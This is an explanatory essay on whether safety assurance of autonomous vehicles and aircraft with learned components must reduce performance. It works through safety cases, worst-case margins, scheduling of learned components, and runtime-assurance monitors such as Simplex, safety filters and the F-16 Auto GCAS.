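# Performance-Based Assurance: Whether Safety Assurance Must Cost Performance, and What Judging Systems by Results Would Require

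## What assurance means, and two meanings of performance

In safety engineering, assurance is justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It has to rest on evidence and on an argument that connects the evidence to the conclusion. Makers of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have worked this way for decades, mostly with machines whose behaviour engineers specified in advance. Autonomous vehicles, drones and robots now contain components that learn their behaviour from data, and people in those fields often say that assurance reduces performance, because the components that perform best are also the hardest to verify. "Performance-based assurance" is a loose name for a proposal to judge a system by how safe it proves to be and let its makers design it as they like.

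An imaginary small, driverless electric vehicle delivers parcels in a suburb. A camera films the road ahead, and a neural network picks out pedestrians, parked cars, dogs and bins. The network is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, which engineers set by training it on example images. Hand-written software then steers, slows or stops the vehicle. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar detector, for road signs, as its worked example.

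### Harm, risk and safety

The vehicle could knock someone down, demolish a garden wall, or stop so abruptly that a cyclist rides into the back of it. All of these are harms in the sense of the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a committee of the main scientific advisory body in the United States: injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines how often harm happens with how severe it is. A broken wing mirror every week is a risk, and so is a dead pedestrian once in twenty years. (The committee does not fix a formula for the combination, so somebody still has to decide how many mirrors weigh as much as a leg.)

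Tolerable risk is the level of risk that society accepts for a given use, and it varies a good deal. The National Academies committee points out that the same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in commercial and military service, and that the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than any passenger would today. Engineers cannot calculate this level by themselves; the committee expects them to set it in discussion with companies, regulators and the public. It needs to be low enough to protect people from harm but high enough to let useful inventions into use.

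Under these definitions, a system is safe when its risk is below the tolerable level. Safety is therefore a matter of degree, and no system has zero risk. Commercial jets come close, and the committee cites a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, someone who flew once a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

### Being safe and being assured

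Suppose that the delivery vehicle would, in the long run, seriously injure one person in every 100 million kilometres, and that the town would accept this rate but not one ten times higher. The vehicle is then safe enough for the town. The maker has driven it a million kilometres without seriously injuring anyone, but nobody can yet show that it is safe enough, because a vehicle ten times as dangerous would also drive that far without a serious injury about nine times in ten.

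Now suppose that a rival maker's paperwork is complete. Its engineers have written down the requirements, traced each one to a piece of software and a test, and signed every review. But nobody who wrote the requirements thought of mobility scooters, so the detector ignores them and the vehicle runs over people riding them.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, has described the same difficulty in aviation. The industry's software standard, DO-178C, sets objectives for developers, such as documenting requirements and measuring test coverage, and sets more of them where failure would be worse. According to Rushby's *Logic and Epistemology*, software whose failure probability should stay around 10⁻³ must meet 26 objectives, and software that should stay around 10⁻⁹ must meet 71. Rushby calls it a conundrum how 45 more objectives relate to a millionfold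 drop in the probability of failure. The objectives may well work, but they concern whether developers built the software correctly, not how often it fails in flight.

The rival's vehicle does not have assurance by the definition above, because a file with such a gap cannot justify anyone's confidence. But even good evidence can mislead, and a maker who did everything right may still be wrong. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, treat assuring safety as two jobs, ensuring it and demonstrating it, and each of the two imaginary makers has done at most one.

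A regulator must therefore decide both how much risk to accept and how sure to be that the risk is really that low. The second decision gets less attention. The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy makes sufficient confidence a separate objective in *Provision of sufficient confidence in the required behaviour*, part of its advice on regulating robots. The centre acknowledges that the level required is a subjective judgement, and has written "To be determined" under "practical guidance".

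### The safety case and the operational domain

Engineers commonly use a safety case to set out their grounds for confidence in a system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. Paterson and colleagues note that regulations and standards for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require one.

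Hawkins and colleagues outline a safety argument for autonomous systems that could be applied to the delivery vehicle. The top claim would be that the vehicle is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. Two claims support it: the vehicle is safe in the conditions it was designed for, and it remains safe if it leaves them. To support the first, the maker argues that it has found the hazardous scenarios (a child running out between parked cars, low sun shining into the camera), that a set of operating rules deals with each scenario, and that the design follows those rules. The maker keeps dividing each claim until it reaches something a reviewer can check, such as a test result. The maker must also argue that its list of scenarios is complete enough, and it should have discovered the mobility scooters while making that argument.

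The weak part of the top claim is "sufficiently safe", because a safety case can show that a vehicle meets a limit but not what the limit should be. Hawkins and colleagues assume that somebody has already supplied an acceptable definition. They explain that defining it is hard because people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous machine than from an equivalent machine under human control, and because autonomy brings new risks that someone has to weigh against its benefits.

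A system's operational domain is the set of conditions in which its maker intends it to work, such as places, weather and speeds. For the delivery vehicle, these might be residential streets that the maker has mapped, in daylight, without snow, at no more than 25 kilometres an hour. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot that faces completely different hazards in a retirement home and in a factory, though it is physically identical in both. A safety case written for one setting does not carry over to the other. It also goes out of date in the same setting, since streets and traffic change. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of American workshops, includes the finding that assurance is "context-dependent and not once and for all".

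The National Academies committee uses "operational domain" more narrowly, to mean the conditions that the training data cover. For example, a carnival float on a sunny afternoon is within the conditions that the maker promised to handle, but it may resemble nothing in the training images.

### Why learned components resist established assurance

The traditional method begins with a written specification. Engineers state what each component must do, build it, and test it against the statement. This works well for brakes and for most software, and it fails at the first step for the obstacle detector, because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixel values. (If anyone could, there would be little need for a neural network.)

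Engineers instead have a collection of examples. Each example is a pair (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*), where *xᵢ* is an image and *yᵢ* is the label a person gave it. Engineers assume that some unknown function *f* produces the right label for every image, so that *y* = *f*(*x*), and they look for a function *h* that approximates *f*. They adjust the network's numbers to reduce its "loss", a measure of how wrong its answers are on the examples. In the National Academies committee's account, the set of training examples takes the place of the component's specification. It contains the requirements only implicitly. If the images contain no mobility scooters, the requirements don't cover them, and a reviewer has no written requirements in which to notice the omission. A network that makes no errors on its training images may still mislabel a new one. Statistical guarantees for new images exist, but, as the committee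 says, they depend on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

Inspection does not help much. A reviewer can read hand-written code and ask what happens when two conditions hold at once, but in a large network the reviewer sees millions or billions of numbers, and the committee considers it impossible to find errors and gaps in coverage by examining them. The errors can be strange. In an example the committee reproduces, AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network from 2012, classified a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich after researchers had altered the image too slightly for people to notice.

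That leaves testing, which is difficult because there are so many possible inputs. A single high-definition video frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with three colour values each, or about 6.2 million values. If each value can take 256 levels, the number of possible frames has some fifteen million digits. This figure exaggerates the problem, because nearly all of those frames are noise that no camera will ever record, and engineers shrink images before a network processes them. But Paterson and colleagues conclude that no one can assemble a complete set of even the real scenes on open roads. It is also unclear what covering most of them would mean. Every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel, so a correct answer on a test image is weak evidence about a new image that a person would consider similar. Existing methods also have difficulty recognising when an input is unlike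 anything in the training data, which is just when the vehicle ought to be careful.

The best computer-vision program cited by the National Academies committee, from a 2019 paper, labels 97.0 per cent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. The committee compares this with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough, because ImageNet accuracy is measured per picture, whereas safety engineers usually count dangerous failures per hour, and a labelling mistake, such as confusing a spaniel with a terrier, need not be dangerous. Even so, no plausible conversion between the two measures would close the gap. The committee seems right to infer that better training alone will not close it either, so engineers have to design vehicles that stay safe when the detector is wrong, for instance by adding radar or laser sensors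 that still work when the camera fails.

A detector's accuracy is therefore different from a vehicle's safety. Paterson and colleagues describe a network that correctly recognises a road sign on a motorway but misjudges its position, so the vehicle stops on the main carriageway in response to a sign meant for drivers in the exit lane.

### Two kinds of performance

Mission performance is how well a system does its job. For the delivery vehicle, this means its speed, the number of parcels it delivers per hour and the share of its routes it completes. Safety performance is the rate and severity of the harm a system causes in operation. Engineers call both "performance", often without saying which they mean, and "assurance costs performance" means something different in each case.

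If "performance" means mission performance, the claim is that a vehicle whose maker can show it to be safe will deliver fewer parcels. When a self-driving car meets something unfamiliar, the National Academies committee wants it to slow down and leave more room, and every such precaution takes time. When a system leaves a larger margin than the situation needs because it is uncertain about the situation, this is called conservatism. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) relied on engineering judgement to trade risk reduction against the system's performance objectives.

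If "performance" means safety performance, the claim is that requiring a maker to show that its vehicle is safe will lead to more injuries. This can happen if, to satisfy an inspector, the maker replaces an accurate neural network with a simple detector that engineers can verify completely but that misses more pedestrians. People would then know the injury rate with more confidence, but the rate would be higher. It can also happen if the demand for proof delays the vehicle's use for five years while human drivers, who in this example are more dangerous, deliver the parcels.

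Some complaints about the cost of assurance concern neither of these. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a more rigorous kind of safety argument, opens with the common view that traditional assurance is slow and expensive and holds back innovation. That complaint is about the developer's time and budget, and a cheap method of assurance could still produce a slow vehicle. Topcu and colleagues hold that a lack of assurance also makes development longer and more expensive.

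Mission performance and safety performance sometimes conflict and sometimes improve together. At one extreme, a vehicle that never leaves the depot harms no one but delivers nothing. A better detector improves both, because it causes less unnecessary braking for plastic bags and misses fewer children.

The term "performance-based assurance" has the same ambiguity and no settled definition. In *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015), a survey of software that adjusts itself while running, the term refers to response time, throughput and utilisation, which are all mission performance. *Assurance Case Along a Safety Continuum* (Anderegg and Ferrell, 2022) applies it to an aircraft safety case that concentrates on safety outcomes throughout the product's life. A companion paper from the same conference, *Holistic Assurance Case for System-of-Systems* (Ferrell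 and Anderegg, 2022), lists "performance and safety properties" as if they were separate.

Separating the two kinds of performance raises two questions. The first is whether assurance must reduce mission performance. It might not, because engineers can, for example, leave the neural network unverified and have a verified monitor overrule it when its choices become dangerous. The loss of performance then depends on how often the monitor steps in. The second is whether assurance can be defined by the safety performance a system achieves, regardless of its design and development. Regulators in several fields already write rules that specify a required result and leave the design to the maker. Someone still has to show that the vehicle achieves the result, and the maker with its million clean kilometres can build up a longer record only by driving among the people the rule is supposed to protect.

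## The argument that assurance must cost performance

The argument that assurance must reduce mission performance has four premises:

1. Assurance restricts the designs that a maker may use or the actions that a system may take.
2. The best result from a smaller set of options cannot exceed the best result from a larger set that contains it.
3. The components that perform best are the ones that nobody can verify.
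4. Safety margins have to cover the worst case.

The claims about restriction and smaller sets show only that assurance cannot raise mission performance above what an unrestricted maker could achieve. They are consistent with no loss at all. The claims about unverifiable components and worst-case margins are meant to show that assurance does lower performance, because it excludes the best components and makes the system move more slowly than it usually needs to.

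### What the inequality proves

Let *A* be the set of everything the maker could build or the vehicle could do, and let *S* be the part of *A* that somebody can show to be acceptably safe. Let *J*(*x*) be the mission performance of an option *x*, for instance the number of parcels it delivers in a day. Then

max { *J*(*x*) : *x* in *S* } ≤ max { *J*(*x*) : *x* in *A* }.

The best option in *S* is also in *A*, so the best option in *A* is at least as good. The cost of assurance is the performance of the best option in *A* minus that of the best option in *S*. It is zero exactly when one of the best options in *A* is also in *S*. For example, if parked cars and speed bumps already keep the delivery vehicle below 20 kilometres an hour, a safety limit of 25 does not reduce its performance.

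So the inequality is true, but it doesn't show how much performance is lost. The two sets also change. A rule that demands evidence confines the maker to *S*, but the maker's own testing can bring new options into *S*, and finding a fault may lead to a better design than the maker would otherwise have had. An argument that treats *S* as fixed leaves out these gains.

### Accident losses

The function *J* counts parcels but not accidents. Suppose an unassured vehicle makes 100 deliveries a day, each worth 10 in some currency, and has one accident per 10,000 deliveries. Each accident costs 200,000. The vehicle earns 1,000 a day and loses an average of 2,000 a day to accidents, so its net yield is −1,000 a day. An assured vehicle is slower and makes 90 deliveries a day, but it has one accident per million deliveries. It earns 900 a day and loses an average of 18 to accidents, so its net yield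 is 882 a day.

Subtracting the accident losses from *J* changes the ranking of the options, but the inequality still holds for the new function. The best option under that function may well lie inside *S*, in which case assurance does not reduce performance.

The example also assumes that the unassured vehicle is dangerous. If it too had only one accident per million deliveries, it would yield 980 a day, and an operator who insisted on the assured vehicle would be giving up 98 a day to know that its vehicle was safe. But an operator without evidence cannot tell which of the two unassured vehicles it has. If it gives a probability *q* to having the dangerous one, it should expect 980 − 1,980*q* a day. With these invented numbers, that falls below 882 once *q* reaches 5 per cent, which makes the slower, assured vehicle the better choice. The right-hand side of the inequality is the yield of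 an operator who knows the accident rate of every option, and nobody knows that rate for unverified options.

Whether assurance reduces the operator's income also depends on who pays for accidents. If the people the vehicle hits bear the 200,000 themselves, the operator earns 1,000 a day without assurance and 900 with it, so assurance costs the operator a tenth of its income. In the example, assurance reduces mission performance by 10 per cent and accidents per delivery by 99 per cent, and combining the two figures requires putting a price on injuries.

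### Systems that nobody may deploy

Topcu and colleagues give a broader reply in their workshop report. One of its main findings is that "no good can come from autonomy without proper assurance". They say a lack of assurance may delay adoption, end in catastrophe, or leave a maker unable to find affordable insurance. If they are right, the alternative to the assured vehicle's 90 deliveries a day is no deliveries.

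Topcu and colleagues take their example from the 2020 pandemic. Drones could have delivered groceries to people at high risk from the virus, but the American aviation regulator allowed only participants in a pilot programme to make commercial drone deliveries. Topcu and colleagues think the regulator was right to worry about assurance. But they add that society will never get the full benefit of such drones unless someone can test the means of assuring them, and they urge the regulator to consider broader trials.

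This reply holds where insurers or customers would reject the unassured system on their own. It is circular where the only obstacle is a rule requiring assurance, because the fact that a rule forbids the alternative does not show that the rule does not reduce performance. "No good" is also a slogan from workshop discussions, unsupported by measurement, and the same report acknowledges that some circumstances call for calculated risks in return for higher performance.

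The report also warns that too strong a requirement, enforced by government, keeps the public safe today but may stifle innovation, leaving society exposed to future shocks. Too weak a requirement puts the public at risk today and gives little protection later. Topcu and colleagues also worry that onerous certification would keep out small companies with something useful to offer. They do not say how strong a requirement should be, but they describe a problem that makes the choice awkward. Makers cannot deploy systems at scale without assurance, and assurance cannot be complete until systems are deployed at scale. To resolve this, they suggest that regulators take calculated risks.

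### Components that nobody can verify

The premise about unverifiable components is well supported for perception. According to the National Academies committee, researchers test the leading methods for verifying neural networks on small image datasets such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and these methods are "orders of magnitude" behind the best perception models. The most precise methods repeatedly split the problem into cases, and the effort grows exponentially with the depth of splitting. The proofs also tend to establish the wrong property. A typical proof shows that slight changes to an image's pixels will not change its label, but a vehicle on the road encounters snow and fog, which no simple set of pixel changes describes.

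But the inequality applies to whole systems, while the premise is about their components. A vehicle that contains an unverified detector can still belong to *S* if the rest of the vehicle keeps the detector's mistakes from hurting anyone, for instance by handing control to a verified backup controller. Topcu and colleagues call for such designs, which let the maker use the best components even if they are unverified.

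### Speed, sight and the worst case

The claim about margins is the one that gives way most under examination. The delivery vehicle is slow, so consider a driverless car on a faster road. It must be able to stop within the distance *d* at which it is certain to detect an obstacle. If it travels at speed *v*, takes a time *t* to react and then brakes at a rate *a*, it needs

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*.

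The first term is the distance the car covers before it brakes, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. Solving for the speed gives *v* ≤ *a*(√(*t*² + 2*d*/*a*) − *t*). With *a* = 6 m/s² and *t* = 0.5 s, a car with guaranteed detection to 40 metres may travel at up to 19.1 m/s (about 69 km/h). Extending the guarantee to 80 metres raises the limit to 28.1 m/s (about 101 km/h).

Suppose that the sensors detect every obstacle at 80 metres, but that the maker's tests so far support a guarantee of only 40. More tests would let the car go 9 m/s faster with the same sensors and brakes. If the road and the motor would allow 36.1 m/s (130 kilometres an hour), the car is driving 17 m/s slower than it otherwise could. The maker's uncertainty accounts for 9 m/s of this difference. Safety requires the other 8 however much evidence the maker gathers, because the car cannot stop within 80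 metres from more than about 28 m/s. More tests allow a higher speed only if they show that the sensors detect obstacles farther away than the maker can already guarantee. If the sensors detect obstacles at only 40 metres in fog, proving this would not let the car go any faster in fog.

UN Regulation 157 ties a car's speed to how far it has been shown to see in much this way. It covers cars that keep themselves in lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The clauses in Law Insider's *Forward detection range Sample Clauses* require the manufacturer to declare how far ahead the car detects other road users, which must be at least 46 metres for a top speed of 60 kilometres an hour. An independent test body must then verify this distance. At the braking rate of 5 m/s² used for the regulation's table of values, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from that speed, which leaves about a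 second to react. UNECE, the UN commission behind the regulation, capped the speed at 60 kilometres an hour "in a first step", and a later version allows 130, according to the Dutch vehicle authority in RDW's *ALKS*. A 2021 session report on GlobalAutoRegs shows that the group preparing the higher speeds worked on detection ranges and on ways to slow the car when its sensors or brakes are impaired.

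### Margins that follow the situation

A fixed worst-case margin is easy to defend but usually larger than necessary. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where engineers can shrink it. One vehicle follows another and must keep enough distance to stop if the leader brakes. The safe gap is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance, *v*²/(2*b*), where *v* is the leader's speed and *b* is the hardest braking it can manage. On a slippery road, *b* is at most *gμ*, gravitational acceleration times the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. Underestimating the friction is dangerous because the leader then stops sooner than the follower expects, so the traditional controller assumes the highest friction the leader could ever meet.

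At 20 m/s, a lead vehicle stops in about 20 metres with a friction coefficient of 1.0 and about 41 metres with a coefficient of 0.5. A following vehicle with information that the road was slippery could drive about 20 metres closer with no loss of safety, provided that its following distance already allowed for its own poor grip.

Groß and colleagues let a learned model estimate the friction and report how uncertain it is that the estimate is high enough. In their simplest arrangement, a supervisor accepts the estimate if the uncertainty is below a fixed limit and otherwise reverts to the worst-case value. In another, the model gives a range of friction values with an uncertainty for each, and a selector picks one whose uncertainty is high enough for the value to be useful but still within the limit. Either arrangement can also adjust the limit to the situation, since a collision at walking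 pace does little harm. In their simulations of vehicles driving in convoy, taking the situation into account improved performance, measured by how far the gap between vehicles could shrink.

The guarantee becomes probabilistic, however, and depends on how accurately the model estimates its own uncertainty. Engineers could also cheat by dividing driving into so many narrow situations that each one looks rare and harmless. Groß and colleagues quote a clause against this from ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles.

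Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, reject the worst case as the general basis for a safety margin. They argue that worst-case assumptions in formal proofs can lead to poor performance, and that a proof that assumes other drivers obey the rules can make the car unsafe. They would set an acceptable frequency for each kind of accident or near-accident and adapt the driving to keep the predicted frequencies below it. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, tried this in simulation with a jaywalking pedestrian and a vehicle following close behind. A car that brakes hard whenever a pedestrian might step out is more likely to be hit from the rear, so planning for the worst case with the pedestrian can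 increase the risk from the vehicle behind. The weak point is again the prediction. The earlier paper lists among its unsolved problems how a car can reliably judge what its own sensors are capable of at a given moment.

The same problem arises within the learned components. Engineers can train a single model to be robust to all the changing conditions it may face, but the National Academies committee warns that such a model may be "extremely conservative" and so perform poorly. The committee expects that mixing several models, or switching between them, would probably work better, but it proposes this as a direction for research and reports no measurements.

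### Safe in the worst case, fast in the typical case

A system can switch between components and still keep a worst-case guarantee. *The Safe and Effective Use of Learning-Enabled Components in Safety-Critical Systems* (Agrawal, Baruah and Burns, 2020) develops a model in which safety must hold in every case, while the designer optimises speed only for typical cases.

In the model, a computation runs through a fixed series of stages, such as the steps from a camera image to a decision. For each stage, the system has several alternative programs and runs exactly one. Each run takes time and yields a "value", a number measuring how much it contributes to the result. Safety means that the values add up to at least a target *V*, and performance means finishing quickly. After every stage, the system measures the value it has so far and may change its plans for the remaining stages.

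Nobody knows in advance what value a run will yield, so each program has two ratings. The guaranteed value *v* is a minimum for all conditions, which engineers might obtain by proof from pessimistic assumptions. The typical value *v*ᵀ is a minimum for all but extremely unlikely conditions, and they might obtain it by extensive measurement. The time *c* is an upper limit, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that actual times stay close to it. In their small example the target is 10 and there are two stages (the letters are added here):

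| Stage | Program | Guaranteed value | Typical value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 6 | 7 | 30 |
| 1 | Q | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | X | 7 | 8 | 50 |
| 2 | Y | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | Z | 3 | 6 | 10 |

A designer who plans for the worst case picks P and then Y, which guarantee 6 + 4 = 10 within 50 time units. No other fixed plan guarantees 10 sooner. Starting with Q and choosing the next step based on its result also guarantees 10, and typically takes only 30 time units, because Q typically yields 6 and Y can guarantee the remaining 4. The designer avoids Q because it may yield only 4. The system would then need X to guarantee the missing 6, and the total time would be 60.

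The gap between 50 and 30 somewhat overstates Q's advantage, because a system that starts with P can also monitor its progress. If P yields its typical 7, the system can switch to Z and finish in 40. Compared with this approach, Q saves 10 units in typical conditions and loses 10 in bad ones. If P and Q fall short equally often, Q is faster on average as long as they do so less than half the time.

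The same table shows how much time the guarantee itself adds. Without it, the system could run Q and then Z in 20 units of time. It would typically obtain 12, which is more than the target, but could be sure of only 7. The guarantee raises the typical time to 30, and planning for the worst case raises it further, to 40 or 50. The inequality holds in this example, and the guarantee does add time, but at least half of the time a cautious designer loses comes from planning for the worst case, which the same guarantee does not require.

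To find such plans in general, Agrawal and colleagues first work backwards through the stages. Let Δᵢ be the largest value that the system can guarantee from stage *i* to the end. After the last stage it is zero, and each earlier Δᵢ is Δᵢ₊₁ plus the largest guaranteed value at stage *i*. If the system still needs a value *r* when it reaches stage *i*, program *j* is safe to run if and only if

*v*ᵢⱼ + Δᵢ₊₁ ≥ *r*.

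A program passes the check if, even when it does as badly as it can, the remaining stages can make up the rest. In the example, Δ for the second stage is 7, so Q passes at the start because its guaranteed 4 plus 7 is 11, which is more than the required 10. After Q yields 6, the system needs 4 more, and Z fails the check because its guaranteed yield is only 3, although it typically yields 6.

Among the safe programs, the system takes the one with the shortest typical time to the end:

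*T*(*i*, *r*) = min over safe *j* of [ *c*ᵢⱼ + *T*(*i*+1, *r* − *v*ᵀᵢⱼ) ].

After the last stage, *T* is zero if the system has reached the target and infinite otherwise. Replacing *v*ᵀ with *v* in this formula gives the method that optimises for the worst case. Both methods use the guaranteed value in the safety check, so they are equally safe.

Finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every instance. Agrawal and colleagues address this by filling in a table of *T* before the system runs, so that during operation it only has to look up its next step. The effort of filling in the table is proportional to the number of stages, the number of programs per stage and the size of the target.

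They compared the two methods on random computations in which every stage had a conventional program and a learned one, which had a lower guarantee but usually a higher typical value. In typical conditions, the method that optimises for the worst case took between 17 and 78 per cent longer on average, depending on the settings. A simple rule of picking the safe program with the highest typical value per unit of time came within 14 per cent of the optimum. Always running the program with the largest guarantee, which sounds like the most prudent rule, took between two and six times as long as the optimum.

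Those percentages should be discounted somewhat. In the simulations, every program yielded exactly its typical value. The typical-case method is optimal by construction under those conditions, so only the size of its advantage is informative. That size depends on the ranges from which the researchers drew their random numbers, and the simulations included no real neural network. The researchers themselves call the evaluation "at best, very preliminary".

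The model also needs a guaranteed minimum for each learned component, but according to the premise about unverifiable components, nobody can supply one. Agrawal and colleagues concede that this is a lot to ask of their field, but see no other way to use such components safely. In the example, suppose that Q is the learned program and engineers can guarantee only 2 units from it. Since 2 + 7 is less than 10, the safety check excludes Q, and the typical time rises from 30 back to 40, however well Q performs in practice.

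Finally, lateness counts only as poor performance in this model, but a correct answer that comes too late is dangerous when a car is approaching a pedestrian. Baruah, Burns and Griffin (2022) added a deadline that the system must meet in every case. In the example, a deadline of 50 would again rule out Q, because the computation takes 60 when Q falls short.

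## Running an unverified controller inside verified limits

Engineers who cannot verify a controller can still limit what it does by putting a simpler, verified program between it and the motors. This program checks every command before the vehicle carries it out, and changes or replaces any that would lead to danger. Engineers call this runtime assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial for control engineers, present it as a way to "sidestep the common trade-off between performance and safety", since engineers can design the main controller for speed and the other program for safety. How much performance the vehicle loses depends on how often the verified program steps in and how drastically it responds.

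### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this idea in a design called the Simplex architecture. A main controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, normally operates the vehicle. A backup controller is simple and verified, and may do nothing but brake. A monitor predicts where each command would take the vehicle, and a switch then sends either the main controller's command or the backup's to the motors.

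The monitor must check whether the vehicle can still avoid a collision, not just whether it has already had one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not crashed, but no controller can prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the safety rule now from the safe set, a smaller group of states from which the backup controller can keep satisfying the rule forever.

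Suppose that the delivery vehicle must keep at least 5 metres from a wall and can brake at 6 m/s². From a speed *v* it stops in *v*²/12 metres, so at a distance *g* from the wall it is in the safe set if

*v*²/12 ≤ *g* − 5.

At 8 m/s the vehicle needs 5.3 metres to stop. If reaction time is ignored, the monitor can leave the main controller in charge until the vehicle is 10.3 metres from the wall.

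In every control cycle, which may last a twentieth of a second, the system does the following:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the vehicle's state at the end of the cycle if it obeys.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the switch passes the command on.
4. If it is not, the switch sends the backup controller's command.

A vehicle that starts in the safe set never leaves it. Each command that passes the check leads to another state in the set, and the backup's command does too, because engineers chose the set so that the backup could always stay inside it. The main controller's design plays no part in this argument. The maker can install a new neural network every week without verifying the monitor, the switch or the backup again. (Hobbs and colleagues add that nobody should treat this as a substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.)

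Finding the safe set is the difficult part. For a vehicle and a wall it takes one line of algebra, but for a machine with many moving parts engineers usually use a region smaller than the true one, which makes the monitor intervene earlier than necessary. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle and check that it ends somewhere known to be safe. Engineers then need to work out only a small region in advance, such as "at rest, away from the wall", but the simulation becomes less accurate the longer the manoeuvre lasts. With this method even the backup controller can go unverified, because if it fails to find a new safe manoeuvre, the vehicle follows the last one that passed the check.

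Some machines have no safe stopping state. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup controller might fly a holding circle in clear airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe a spacecraft whose backup moves it into an orbit that keeps clear of its neighbour. Cars and delivery vehicles can stop, but "at rest" belongs in the safe set only where the operational domain makes it safe to stand still.

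### Changing the command as little as possible

A Simplex switch is crude. In one cycle the vehicle is doing what its main controller wants, and in the next it is braking as hard as it can. A safety filter looks instead for the permitted command closest to the requested one. In a common form it solves this problem in every cycle:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_des‖² subject to *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*αh*(*x*).

Here *x* is the vehicle's state, *u*_des is the main controller's command, and *u* is the command the filter sends. The function *h* measures how far the vehicle is from breaking the rule, and *ḣ* is its rate of change. *h* is positive within the limit and zero at the limit. The constraint lets *h* fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all once it reaches zero. The constant *α* sets how fast *h* may fall.

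For the vehicle and the wall, *h* = *g* − 5. If the command *u* is the speed towards the wall, then *ḣ* = −*u*, and the constraint becomes *u* ≤ *α*(*g* − 5). With *α* = 0.5 per second and a requested speed of 8 m/s, the limit at 15 metres from the wall is 0.5 × 10 = 5 m/s, so the filter reduces the request to 5 m/s. At 25 metres the limit is 10 m/s, and the filter leaves the request unchanged. The filter begins to act at 21 metres, where the limit is 8 m/s.

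The filter makes the smallest change it can at each moment, but this does not give the quickest trip. Suppose the vehicle has to travel from 21 metres to 6 metres from the wall. If it drives at 8 m/s and brakes at the last moment, it stops there after about 2.5 seconds. With the filter, the trip takes 5.5 seconds. The extra 3 seconds are not needed for safety, since a vehicle with these brakes could be moving at 8 m/s when it is 15 metres from the wall and still stop in time.

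A larger *α* would save time by letting the filter act later. But the formula assumes that the vehicle can change speed instantly, and a real vehicle takes time to brake. At 8 m/s, following the filter's limit requires a deceleration of 8*α*, which is 4 m/s² when *α* is 0.5 and 8 m/s² when *α* is 1. The brakes can provide at most 6 m/s², so with *α* = 1 the vehicle would exceed the filter's limit, which could not happen if it changed speed instantly. Engineers can include speed and braking in the model, but this makes the problem harder to solve.

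Specialists disagree about whether switching or filtering gives the rougher ride. Hobbs and colleagues associate switching with "chatter", rapid flipping between commands that wears out motors and annoys passengers, and say that filters avoid it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, instead criticise filters because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set turn their constraints on and off. The wall example supports Hobbs and colleagues. An error of 0.2 metres in the measured distance changes the filtered speed by 0.1 m/s, whereas at the edge of the Simplex safe set the same error could make the difference between 8 m/s and full braking. Filters work less well with several constraints and complicated dynamics, because the optimisation may then take too long for a control cycle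 or have no solution.

Keeping the backup in control until the vehicle is well inside the safe set is a fairly simple remedy for chatter in a switching design, because a small disturbance then does not immediately trigger another switch. This slightly reduces mission performance, since the main controller regains control later.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

ASTM International's standard F3269 covers runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it was the first standard of its kind, and its second edition, F3269-21, published in 2021, allows filters as well as switches. The standard puts the burden of verification on the monitor, the backup and the switching logic, so a maker can use a complex controller that could not meet the ordinary certification rules.

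The standard also allows several backups in one aircraft, for instance one each to avoid the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. An aircraft may need two of them at the same time. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it might enter a no-fly zone while avoiding a hill. A system that plans for all the dangers together can choose a better manoeuvre, but it takes longer to develop and costs much more.

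The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a form of runtime assurance, has flown on F-16 fighters since autumn 2014. The main controller is the human pilot. The monitor continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the path comes within a buffer of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

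The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. If the navigation unit failed, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so Auto GCAS does not act when a subsystem it relies on has failed. It also does not act during landing or aerial refuelling. Pilots would not tolerate false alarms. One told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

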